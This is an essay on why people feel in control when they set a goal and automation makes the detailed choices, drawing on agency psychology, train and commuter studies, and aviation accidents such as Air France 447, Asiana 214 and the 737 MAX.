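# Control of goals and control of details: why people feel in control when automation makes the small choices

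## Levels of control and the feeling of being in control

People who use automation hand some choices to a machine and keep others. A driver with a navigation app still steers but no longer picks the route. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives an address and decides almost nothing after that. Engineers have spent decades classifying how much of a task a machine does, and psychologists have separately studied the feeling of being in control, which they call the sense of agency. Both subjects bear on why people often feel in control of a journey or a task when they have set its goal and left the details to something or someone else.

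A woman driving to a hospital appointment makes choices at three levels. At the goal level, she decides to be at the hospital by nine. At the plan level, she decides to take the ring road and avoid the town centre. At the execution level, she makes hundreds of small choices over forty minutes about steering, braking and when to pull out, which people usually call low-level control. She could delegate the choices at any of these levels, which means handing them over while keeping authority over the trip. The claim to examine is that she will still feel in control if an app picks the ring road and the car steers, as long as she chose the hospital.

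In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, Conn (2017) notes that most people let Google Maps choose a route and many look forward to self-driving cars, then asks whether they would let the car choose the destination. Conn suspects that they might not, even if the car could work out that they wanted to eat, because people usually have a particular restaurant in mind. This question to readers is not evidence, and it doesn't distinguish between wanting to choose the destination and feeling in control because of that choice. The example also shows that what counts as a goal depends on how the person thinks of the trip, since the restaurant can be either a means of getting lunch or the goal that the route serves.

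The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, gave the example of a walking robot. No operator wants to decide where each foot lands, and operators are content to leave that to the machine, provided that its choices do not conflict with a higher-level command. This condition limits what the machine may do in pursuit of the goal. Greene thought it much harder to set such a limit for open-ended work. Someone who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that the employee should break no laws and should not spend all the company's money.

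### Two hierarchies of action

Traffic psychologists have long divided driving in a similar way. The Dutch psychologist John Michon set out the standard version in 1985, with three levels. At the strategic level, the driver plans the trip, choosing the destination, route and means of transport, and how much time and money to spend. At the tactical level, the driver deals with traffic as it comes, for instance by turning at a junction, overtaking or accepting a gap. At the operational level, the driver works the wheel and pedals, largely by habit. A driver can think about a route for minutes, while an overtaking decision takes seconds and a steering correction a fraction of a second. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a coarser split between inner-loop control, which is handling the vehicle, and outer-loop control, which concerns the strategic reasons for making the trip.

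Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, divides intentions rather than tasks into three levels, and her scheme covers action in general. A *distal* intention sets the goal and prompts the person to plan how to reach it. A person can form one years ahead, but it necessarily leaves many details open, so forming it takes some faith in one's ability to fill them in later. A *proximal* intention starts the action now and fits the plan to the situation as the person perceives it. A *motor* intention sets the exact parameters of a movement and corrects them during the movement. The higher intentions persist after the lower ones form, so all three can operate together, each with its own form of control, which Pacherie calls rational, situational and motor control respectively. Rational control includes checking that each step of the plan has worked before starting the next, and watching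 for side effects bad enough to justify changing course or giving up. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, revisit the model and describe it as a bridge between the philosophy of intention and empirical work on motor control.

Neither hierarchy lines up exactly with goal, plan and execution:

| Level | On the drive to the hospital | Michon | Pacherie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Be at the hospital by nine | Strategic | Distal |
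| Plan | Take the ring road | Strategic | Distal |
| Execution, coarser part | Overtake the bus now | Tactical | Proximal |
| Execution, finer part | Turn the wheel slightly to the left | Operational | Motor |

Both put destination and route in a single top level and split execution into two levels. Combining destination and route does little harm when a person drives herself. It becomes inconvenient when she chooses the destination and an app chooses the route, which is the most common form of delegation on the road.

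People do not consciously make most of the choices in the bottom row, even when no machine is involved. Pacherie describes an experiment in which volunteers pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped or changed colour just as the hand set off. They were told to follow a jump but to stop at a change of colour. When the target did both, their hands swerved to the new position anyway during a window of roughly 200 to 290 milliseconds. In other pointing studies, people corrected for a displaced target without noticing either the displacement or their own correction. People do not conclude from this that they have lost control of their arms. They can therefore feel in control without consciously choosing the finest details, at least when those details belong to their own bodies. This may not hold for a car's steering motor, because its corrections do not come from the person's own motor commands.

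### Felt control and actual control

Actual control is the power to make an outcome follow one's intention, including the power to stop or correct whatever is producing the outcome. Felt control is the experience of being in control, and experiments have shown that it can differ from actual control.

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people experience an act as willed when a thought of the act comes just before it, the thought fits the act, and no other cause is apparent. In their experiment, some people came to believe that they had intentionally caused an action they had been forced to perform, because the experimenters had led them to think of it just beforehand. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, a review by Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), describes an experiment in which volunteers typed letters at random for five minutes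 without seeing the screen. They had earlier come across the word "deer" in what looked like an unrelated task. Afterward, they rated how far they had authored various words that a program had supposedly found in their typing. They had typed none of the words, yet they claimed more authorship of "deer" than of the rest. Pacherie cites experiments in which people made the opposite mistake and attributed their own actions to somebody else.

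The same problem arises in a driverless taxi with a stop button. If the button has come loose from its wiring, the passenger may feel as much in control as she did when it worked. Someone has to press the button to find out whether she can actually stop the taxi.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) divides felt control into two kinds, a distinction now common in psychology. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective background sense of "I did that", which people mostly notice when something goes wrong. The judgement of agency is a person's conclusion, on reflection after the event, about who or what caused an outcome.

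Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about it. Didion and colleagues, for example, had people play a simple game and then rate to what extent they had caused a character to move, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (fully). Asking about the feeling would turn it into a judgement, so psychologists measure it indirectly, usually through the perception of time. When people act voluntarily and the act has an effect, they tend to perceive the two as closer together in time than they were, which is called *intentional binding*.

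In a made-up example, a volunteer presses a key at a moment of her choosing, and a tone sounds 400 milliseconds later. She estimates the gap at 320 milliseconds, an error of 320 − 400 = −80. In a comparison trial, a device pushes her finger down on the key, and she estimates the same 400-millisecond gap at 430, an error of +30. The gap after the voluntary press seemed 110 milliseconds shorter, which the experimenter takes as a sign of a stronger feeling of agency. People are poor at judging such short times, so experimenters average over many trials. They also have to account for the length of the gap, which itself strongly affects the error. Didion and colleagues removed that effect statistically before comparing their conditions.

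This is the interval-estimation method. In the older clock method, the volunteer watches a hand sweep round a dial and reports where it stood at the press or, in a separate block of trials, at the tone. That takes longer, but it shows which of the two events has shifted. Berberian and colleagues reproduce the original data of the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his collaborators, who used a real gap of 250 milliseconds. Compared with trials in which only one of the events occurred, people placed a voluntary press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, which left an apparent gap of 189 milliseconds (250 − 15 − 46). When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, people placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, and the apparent gap grew to 308 milliseconds.

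Researchers disagree about how far binding measures the sense of agency. People also show binding when they watch someone else press the key, so it may not be specific to the feeling of "I did that". Some researchers think the perception of a cause triggers it, with or without an intention. Pacherie thinks binding may be a necessary part of the sense of agency but cannot be enough for it. Most studies use a key press and a tone less than a second apart. One group found binding across gaps of up to four seconds, but only ratings can measure how a passenger feels about a forty-minute journey. The choice of measure can also change the result. In Didion and colleagues' game, people who gave a computer a specific instruction judged that they had caused the outcome, but their binding results suggested that they did not feel they had.

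### Why choosing the goal might be enough

One explanation is *action identification theory*, which the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed in the 1980s to account for how people describe what they are doing. Any act can be truthfully described in many ways. For example, a woman may be moving her foot, driving a car, going to hospital and looking after her health, all at the same time. Vallacher and Wegner proposed that people guide an act by one of these descriptions at any given time, that they tend to move to higher-level, more purposeful descriptions when they can, and that they return to a lower-level one when the act stops going smoothly. In one of their studies, people drank coffee from an ordinary cup or a heavy, awkward one, and those with the awkward cup were more likely to describe what they were doing in terms of lifting and swallowing.

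Applied to delegation, the theory implies that a machine can take over the details without changing what a person thinks she is doing. She can truthfully say "I am going to the hospital" whoever steers. She should shift to a more detailed description only when something goes wrong, such as the car braking hard for no visible reason, and then she will be attending to choices she no longer makes. The theory also implies that people will differ. A learner who thinks of driving as working the clutch loses the whole activity when the gearbox is automatic, and so does an enthusiast who drives for its own sake, while a bored commuter loses almost nothing. But Vallacher and Wegner's theory is about how people describe their actions, and such a description isn't enough for a feeling of control, since a prisoner in a van can also say truthfully that he is going to the hospital. The purpose must also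 be the person's own. Even then, the theory bears more directly on how people judge their part in an action than on what they feel from moment to moment.

The *comparator account* comes from research on motor control. When the brain issues a command to move, it also uses a copy of the command to predict the result. It can then compare the state the person wants, the state it predicts and the state the senses detect. Mismatches drive corrections and learning, and a close match contributes to the feeling of being in control. Pacherie extends the idea from movements to plans. On her account, how much people feel in control is a weighted result of such comparisons at the motor, situational and rational levels. The results can differ between levels, as when someone carries out a bad plan perfectly or performs clumsily but still reaches the goal.

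Delegation removes only some of these comparisons. When the car steers, the woman issues no steering commands, so she has no motor prediction to check. She can still compare where she wants to be, where she expects to be and where she is. The account therefore predicts that her immediate feeling of control will weaken, but her considered judgement that she is in control will hold up if the trip goes as intended. How the two balance depends on the weights, which the theory does not specify.

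Pacherie's account makes one prediction that action identification does not. Pacherie holds that people need confident expectations as well as good results to feel in control. A beginner at tennis whose shot happens to land in the corner feels little control over it because she could not have predicted it. By the same reasoning, a passenger whose car reaches the hospital on time through a series of unexpected turns should feel less in control than one whose car did what she expected, even though both chose the destination and got there. If choosing the goal were all that mattered, both would feel equally in control.

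Pacherie also distinguishes feeling *in control* from feeling that one *has to exert control*. The second feeling comes with the effort of correcting and resisting, and it can strengthen a person's sense of being engaged in an action even when the result falls short. On a smooth automated journey, a person can feel very much in control without feeling that she has to exert any. She gets just the outcome she wanted while hardly doing anything, which may be why effortless control is so ambiguous to introspection.

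Under either explanation, feeling in control is not a reliable sign of being in control. Pacherie thinks the feeling is generally trustworthy because it depends on the same mechanisms that guide action, but she grants that events sometimes match a prediction by luck. Automation creates more opportunities for such matches. For example, if a passenger wants to turn left and the car was already going to, the turn matches the passenger's prediction exactly, even though the passenger didn't cause it.

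### What a single scale leaves out

Engineers call it *supervisory control* when a person sets targets for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Berberian and colleagues describe the spread of automation as a shift from direct control to supervision. They warn that this shift can leave people badly placed to take over when the machine fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

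The best-known scale for grading the shift is a ten-step list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version that later authors usually reproduce, the person does everything at step 1. At step 2 the computer offers options, at step 3 it narrows them down, and at step 4 it suggests one. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time. At steps 7 to 9 it acts first, and the steps differ in whether it tells the person afterwards. At step 10 it acts without regard to the person. The car industry has its own scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and comes from the standards body SAE International.

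Lists like this are good at showing who has the last word on a given decision, but giving a whole system one number can hide which kind of choice has been delegated. Suppose the woman's app proposes a route and waits for her to accept it, while she does all the driving. Her neighbour chooses his own route, and his car does the driving but waits for his approval before each lane change. Both arrangements are step 5, although she has delegated a choice at the plan level and he has delegated choices at the execution level. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers should grade the gathering of information, its analysis, the decision and the action separately. This is an improvement, but it divides each decision into stages and still does not separate the destination from the route.

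In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both, and argues that such designs can improve human performance. For example, a phone camera sets focus and exposure faster than a photographer could, but the person still decides what to photograph, sees the picture at once and can retake it. Shneiderman accepts that some situations need full human control and others full computer control, and warns against too much of either. He is not against automation, and the University of Maryland quotes him objecting to a journalist's portrayal of him as a critic of AI.

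The argument shows that more automation need not mean less control, but not that people keep control whenever they set the goal, because "high human control" can refer to quite different powers. The photographer can inspect the result within a second and discard it without harm, while the woman on the ring road has no way to undo a collision. If she delegates the steering, she still chooses the hospital, but whether she has any actual control over how she gets there depends on what she can see of the car's behaviour, how quickly she can override it, and whether the override works.

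## Passengers who choose only the destination

The woman with the hospital appointment could also take the train. She would decide whether to travel, which departure to catch, where to get on and off and, if there was room, where to sit. If two lines served the hospital, she could choose between them. She would not control how the train runs. The track fixes its path, the timetable fixes its stops, signallers and their equipment control when it may proceed, and the driver controls its speed.

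A train passenger has less control than someone who delegates a task, because she has no authority over the driver, who follows the railway's instructions. She can get off at the next station, but she cannot redirect the train. Her only direct power over it is the emergency brake, which can only stop it. The Local's *Passenger brings Denmark-Sweden train to emergency stop* (2019) describes a man who pulled the brake and stopped his train after discovering that he was going the wrong way.

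Choosing a destination gives train passengers no control over getting there, and even getting off depends on the train reaching a platform. The Local's *Passengers trapped on sweltering train* (2010) reports that a Stockholm to Gothenburg express broke down between stations in hot weather in July 2010 and stood there for six hours. The air conditioning failed, and the free food and drink soon ran out.

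### When the driver disappears

An international standard, IEC 62267, sorts urban railways into five grades of automation according to who is responsible for each function. Britain's rail regulator reproduces the full list in guidance on unattended trains, Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024). In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Grade | Keeping trains apart | Accelerating and braking | Watching for obstacles | Doors | Emergencies |
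|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 1 | Signalling system | Driver | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 2 | Signalling system | Driver, usually through automatic equipment | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 3 | Signalling system | Automatic equipment | Automatic equipment | Staff or equipment | Staff |
| 4 | Signalling system | Automatic equipment | Automatic equipment | Equipment | Equipment, control-room staff or both |

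A tram in street traffic is at grade 0 of automation. London's Docklands Light Railway, which has attendants but no drivers, is nominally at grade 3. Grade 4 trains need no staff on board. According to *Automated metros*, a page from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, 48 cities had at least one grade 4 metro line by the end of 2020, and these lines made up 8% of the world's metro track.

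The passenger makes the same choices in every row of the table. Someone riding the driverless Copenhagen Metro picks a station, boards and gets off just as she would on a line with drivers. She loses a person at the front who might notice a damaged track or respond to trouble in the carriage. The Office of Rail and Road expects the operator to replace that person with something at least as safe. Before an unattended train leaves a platform, the system must confirm that no emergency alarm is outstanding, that every door is shut and that nothing is in the way. Passengers should be able to speak directly to a controller in an emergency. Between stations, they should be able to use the emergency doors only once the train has stopped and can no longer move by itself. So a passenger can still call for help, but her control depends on an intercom and whoever answers it. Some metros that could run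 unattended put staff on board anyway, according to Community of Metros' *Research*, a summary of work on unattended lines.

Passengers' views on driverless trains seem to depend on the kind of train. *Autonomous rail transport* (German Aerospace Center, 2026) reports that when passengers and staff were asked about trains at automation grade 3 and above, passengers were more favourable to automation in urban transport than on long journeys. If choosing the destination were enough for them to feel in control, they should not mind whether either train has a driver. Train crews feared that their jobs would lose variety and self-determination, which makes sense because they would give up low-level choices that passengers never had.

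These answers measure acceptance rather than felt control, and long journeys differ from urban ones in several ways, including speed, the distance between stops and what people have experienced. Europe's Rail (2026), the European Union's rail research partnership, notes that driverless metros run in cities across the world, while driverless trains on main lines are mostly still on trial and mostly carry freight. It concludes that the public probably has a poor understanding of what autonomous passenger trains would be like. Most people with opinions about long-distance driverless trains have therefore never used one. The same is true of robotaxis, since Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) puts riders at one adult in twenty.

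### Stress on the way to work

Commuters offer better evidence because they make the same journey several times a week. *Comparing stress of car and train commuters* (Wener and Evans, 2011) compared drivers and train passengers in the New York area who had similar backgrounds, starting points and destinations. Both groups reported similar and relatively high levels of control, contrary to expectation, according to a summary of the research in Travelwest's *Commuting to work and traveller stress*. If felt control came mainly from steering and braking, the drivers should have reported far more of it. The drivers did report more stress and worse moods, and the extra effort and unpredictability of driving largely accounted for the difference.

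That is about the most direct evidence from passengers that people can feel in control without making the detailed choices. But the commuters had chosen how to travel, so people who feel helpless on trains may have chosen to drive.

Most other studies of rail commuters measured stress, which may be related to a lack of felt control but is not the same thing. Lundberg (1975, *Urban Commuting*) studied men who regularly took the train into Stockholm, some riding the whole route and others boarding halfway. On two mornings, one before and one after petrol rationing began in 1974, he measured the adrenaline in their urine and asked how crowded the train felt. The trains were fuller on one morning than on the other. Perceived crowding rose with the square of the number of passengers, so a train with twice as many people felt four times as crowded. Adrenaline was higher in both groups when the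 train was fuller, but lower in the men who rode the whole route than in those who boarded halfway.

In *Stress on the Train* (1978), a four-day study of male commuters into Stockholm, Jerome Singer, Ulf Lundberg and Marianne Frankenhaeuser found that the men who had been on the train longest were the least stressed. Wener and Evans (2004), in *The Impact of Mode and Mode Transfer on Commuter Stress*, attribute this to control, because passengers who board early have more seats to choose from. If so, a small choice that has nothing to do with driving the train can make the ride less stressful.

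But the early boarders also had an emptier train at the start and more time to settle down, and they were not randomly assigned to live at the end of the line. The seat may also matter more than choosing it. Evans and Wener (2007), in *Crowding and personal space invasion on the train*, studied 139 rush-hour commuters and found that crowding in the seats nearby affected stress but the density of the whole carriage did not. A passenger who happened to get a good seat might do as well as one who picked it. Longer rides don't always go with less stress, either. The Los Angeles Times (2006) described a study of 208 people commuting by train from New Jersey to Manhattan, in which stress rose with the length of the trip.

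Gary Evans and Richard Wener have put more weight on predictability. They argue that passengers who cannot influence a train can still prepare for what it will do, which gives them a form of cognitive control. Evans, Wener and Phillips (2002), in *The Morning Rush Hour*, tested the idea on 56 commuters travelling from New Jersey to Manhattan. Each rated how predictable the commute was, with items such as "I can usually predict when I get to work", and how stressful it was. They also gave a saliva sample on leaving the train and another at home at the same time of day on a weekend, so the researchers could measure how much the commute raised the stress hormone cortisol. The rise averaged 0.26 micrograms per decilitre in the third of commuters with the most predictable journeys and 0.39 in the third with the least predictable. Unpredictability accounted for about 11% of the variation in reported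 stress after adjustment for income, and 7% of the variation in cortisol after adjustment for income and resting levels. It had no significant effect on a proofreading test, which the researchers used to measure motivation.

Those effects are modest and come from a small, prosperous group of volunteers, and stressed people may judge their trains more harshly. The 2004 study had a stronger design because New Jersey Transit opened a direct service to midtown Manhattan partway through it. Wener and Evans collected usable data from 121 commuters, some of whom switched to the direct service while others kept changing trains at Hoboken. On a scale from 1 to 5, average stress fell from 3.22 to 3.07 among those who switched and rose from 3.20 to 3.32 among the rest.

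The switchers also rated their commute as more predictable than before, but this did not statistically account for the drop in stress. The new service did not significantly change how much control people felt they had over the commute. Wener and Evans suspect that their commuters' ratings varied too little to reveal an effect, and they may be right. Still, the study gives reason not to treat low stress as a sign of high felt control, because people can find a journey easier just because they no longer have to change trains.

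### Passengers in the air

An airline passenger chooses a destination, a departure and perhaps a seat, as a train passenger does, yet many people feel helpless in the air. Fear of flying is usually a mixture of several fears, including fears of crashing, heights, confinement and having a panic attack with no way out. A passenger may have one of these fears without another, such as dreading confinement while trusting the pilot completely.

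Believing you have control can reduce panic even when you have none. In *The Influence of an Illusion of Control on Panic Attacks* (1989), William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide, which tends to bring on panic. They told the patients that a dial would reduce the gas whenever a light was on. The light came on for only half the patients, and the dial never worked. Eight of the ten patients without the light had a panic attack, compared with two of the ten who believed they could turn down the gas. The experiment did not involve aircraft, which, unlike trains, have no handle that lets passengers stop the ride, but it suggests that a passenger who believes she could stop it may be calmer, whether or not she could.

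People who drive instead of flying for the sake of control may come to harm as a result, because driving is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes on American roads in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in earlier years. He estimated that 353 additional people had died because travellers drove instead of flying, more than the number who died aboard the four hijacked planes. In a 2006 paper he extended the period to a year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

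Nobody knows which of the people who died would otherwise have flown, so the estimate depends on the baseline and on what else changed that autumn. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Jenny Su and colleagues argued that the evidence did not show a general switch from planes to cars. They found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast and linked it to impaired driving by people under stress. In a 2012 reply, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer compared states and found that driving had increased more near New York and in places with more roads and cars, and that deaths had risen where driving had. Their comparison makes it likely that some people drove instead of flying, but the exact number of deaths this caused remains uncertain.

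Even if the number were correct, it would be weak evidence about control, because crash statistics cannot show why people chose to drive. Gigerenzer's own explanation is that people dread events that kill many at once. Some travellers may also have wanted to do the driving themselves, since drivers tend to overrate their control over accidents, but others may have been avoiding hijackers or the new airport queues.

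### Why a train may feel different from a plane

Moment-to-moment predictability might explain the difference, but timetables cannot, since both trains and planes have them. A train passenger can see a station coming and knows what braking feels like, while an air passenger who feels a sudden drop or hears the engines change often doesn't know why. She also cannot tell whether the pilot or the autopilot is responding. On Pacherie's account, such surprises should weaken the feeling of control even if the plane lands on time. An announcement could then strengthen it without giving the passenger any new power. This fits with *Passenger requirements and behaviour in metro systems* (Haferl, 2025), in which metro passengers particularly wanted clear information on unfamiliar or disrupted journeys.

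Vehicles also differ in how easily passengers can leave. Metro passengers can get off every few minutes, which might help explain why the German respondents were happier with automation in cities. Plane passengers can't leave until they land, but passengers on a nonstop express train are almost as stuck. If this explanation is right, a two-hour nonstop train ride should feel much like a two-hour flight to someone whose main fear is confinement. If it doesn't, the altitude or the thought of crashing probably matters more.

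The effect of familiarity is harder to isolate, because frequent passengers have learned what to expect but have also chosen to keep travelling. Some evidence comes from *A Controlled Study of Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for the Fear of Flying*, in which Barbara Rothbaum and colleagues (2000) taught patients to manage anxiety and then exposed them to either a virtual plane or a real one at an airport. Both groups improved more than people on a waiting list, though neither had gained any control over an aircraft. However, the patients had also learned to control their own reactions, so familiarity alone may not explain the improvement.

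The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term *proxy control* for cases in which people get what they want through others who have the skill or power to bring it about. People often prefer this to acting for themselves, because the proxy is better at the job or because they do not want the burden. The drawback, in Bandura's view, is that their security depends on the proxy's competence and goodwill. This describes a train passenger rather well. She relies on a driver, signallers, engineers and a regulator to get her to the hospital. She cannot direct any of them, but she has good reason to rely on them if they are competent.

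Trust of this kind could explain why passengers remain calm when a machine takes over from the driver, if they think the same institutions are looking after the machine. It explains the difference between trains and planes less easily, because airlines also have trained crews and strict regulators. Many fearful flyers know this and accept that flying is safe. They can believe the pilot is in control without feeling in control themselves.

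## Pilots who set the route and let the autopilot fly

Nervous passengers rely on pilots, who in turn hand over most of the flying to the autopilot. On a long flight, pilots may steer by hand for only a few minutes at the start and end. Unlike passengers, they have the authority to take back the choices they have delegated, but to do so in practice they must notice that they need to and still know how.

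### From the route to the stick

Pilots rarely choose the goal of a flight. The airline sets the destination, and although the captain can divert to another airport, the crew's choices usually begin at the plan level. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes how pilots program a flight management computer before departure. They enter a sequence of waypoints with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each waypoint in turn.

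Pilots can depart from the programmed route by turning a knob on the autopilot panel to select a new heading, altitude or speed. The crew of Air France flight 447 did this over the Atlantic at about 2.08 a.m. on 1 June 2009, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. They selected a heading 12 degrees to the left and slowed down slightly, probably to avoid bad weather shown on the radar. The autopilot made all the control movements for the turn.

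At the execution level, the pilot moves a stick or control column and sets the engine power, but may still make few of the decisions. A *flight director* shows crossbars on the main display that indicate how far to raise the nose or bank, so a pilot who follows them is making movements that a computer has calculated. An *autothrottle* can also control engine power while the pilot steers. A pilot who is "flying by hand" may therefore have delegated much of the work, and needs to know exactly which parts.

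### Limits that stop the pilot and limits that resist

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which calculate how to move the surfaces on the wings and tail. On an Airbus A330 in normal conditions, moving the stick forward or back requests a load factor, meaning how many times the aircraft's weight the wings must support. Moving it sideways requests a rate of roll. If the pilot lets go, the computers hold the aircraft roughly on its current path.

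The computers also prevent the pilot from exceeding limits on the aircraft's pitch, bank, load factor, speed and *angle of attack*, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a certain angle of attack, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. BEA explains that while this protection works, the aircraft won't stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. It also won't bank beyond 67 degrees.

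In Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank when the aircraft banks past about 35 degrees, and the column becomes harder to pull back as the aircraft nears a stall. A pilot who uses enough force can still go past either limit.

Supporters of the Airbus approach argue that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull back as far as possible without judging how much the aircraft can take. Boeing's supporters argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that damaging an aircraft is better than losing it. They often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice the usual design limit, and landed the badly damaged aircraft with everyone alive. Defenders of firm limits can reply that a protected aircraft would have been much less likely to roll into such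 a dive.

Firm limits also depend on accurate data. In 2008, faulty angle-of-attack readings caused a Qantas A330 to pitch down violently, injuring more than 100 people, and the captain reported that his first pull on the stick seemed to do nothing. Comparing the two manufacturers' accident records doesn't settle the argument, because their aircraft differ in many other ways.

Airbus's computers can remove the limits when their data appears unreliable. The A330 compares three airspeed measurements and normally uses the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those also disagree too much, or the measured speed drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the aircraft switches to a mode called *alternate law*, which has fewer protections. The same loss of airspeed data disconnects the autopilot, so the pilots can end up flying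 by hand when the computers no longer prevent a stall.

### Air France 447: four minutes by hand

This happened to flight 447 two minutes after the crew had turned left. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The BEA calculates that on an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet, such a blockage could make the displayed speed drop from 272 knots to 97 with no change in the aircraft's actual speed.

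At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the automatic control of engine power. The copilot flying the aircraft moved the stick widely from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling. It hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

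The crew first lost control at the execution level. The goal and the route had not changed, and the aircraft needed only moderate corrections to keep its wings level. In alternate law, it would have stayed close to level flight without the pilots pulling back on the stick. The pilots also failed to work out what was wrong, and several features of the cockpit made that harder. The cockpit displayed no message that the computers had rejected the airspeed measurements. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, which may have led the pilot to keep the nose up.

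The stall warning was especially misleading. It stopped whenever all three measured speeds fell below 60 knots, because the designers did not trust the angle-of-attack sensors at such low speeds. Deep in the stall, the warning could therefore restart when the pilot lowered the nose and stop when he raised it. BEA suggests the pilot may have believed the aircraft could not stall, which would have been true a minute earlier.

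"I don't have control of the plane at all," one of the pilots said. Yet the BEA found that the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout. He controlled the surfaces but couldn't make the aircraft do what he intended, because he didn't understand what it was doing.

Other crews might have done no better. BEA found that pilots in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed and had often doubted stall warnings. Neither copilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude. French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus are criminally liable. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that an appeal court convicted both companies in May 2026, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that the pilots' actions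 were part of. Both companies plan to appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

### Asiana 214: nobody was controlling the speed

The Air France crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected, but in July 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214 did not realise that their autothrottle had stopped controlling the aircraft's speed. Their Boeing 777 struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

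The aircraft was too high on the approach, so the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to help it descend. Instead, the aircraft began to climb towards a higher altitude already set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. In this mode the autothrottle leaves the levers where the pilot has put them, but he believed that it would still maintain the speed.

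The NTSB found that the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if the pilots had then switched off both flight directors at the same time. They had an informal habit of switching both off and turning one back on, but this time the two were never off together. The aircraft dropped below the correct approach path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet a minute with the engines at idle. The pilot monitoring the approach did not call out "speed" until the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots, when the target was 137. He added full power, but it was too late to climb away.

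The crew still had the right runway and a clear view of it. They had lost control of one execution-level choice, engine power, because they thought the automation was setting it. Any of them could have pushed the levers forward in time if they had been watching the speed, but feeling in control of the speed made them less likely to check it.

The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach, but also listed the automation's complexity and Boeing's poor documentation of it as contributing factors. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports Asiana's argument that the crew's belief was reasonable and that the autothrottle should have kept the aircraft at a safe speed. The argument has some merit, because the 777's autothrottle could normally add power if the speed fell too low, but HOLD disabled that function. Still, the crew would not have needed to know this if they had checked the airspeed.

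### The 737 MAX: a function the crew did not know they had

Neither crew fully understood its automation, but both knew the systems existed. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had not been told about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It was supposed to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, whose engines were smaller and further back. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, so it could move the tail while pilots thought they were flying entirely by hand.

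Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) presents the Indonesian investigators' findings. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which was giving false readings, and neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned the system.

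More than 20 times, the captain raised the nose with the electric trim switches on his control column, and MCAS pushed it back down. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back would have interrupted this kind of tail movement, but Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS. The captain then handed the aircraft to his first officer, whose corrections were too short to counteract MCAS.

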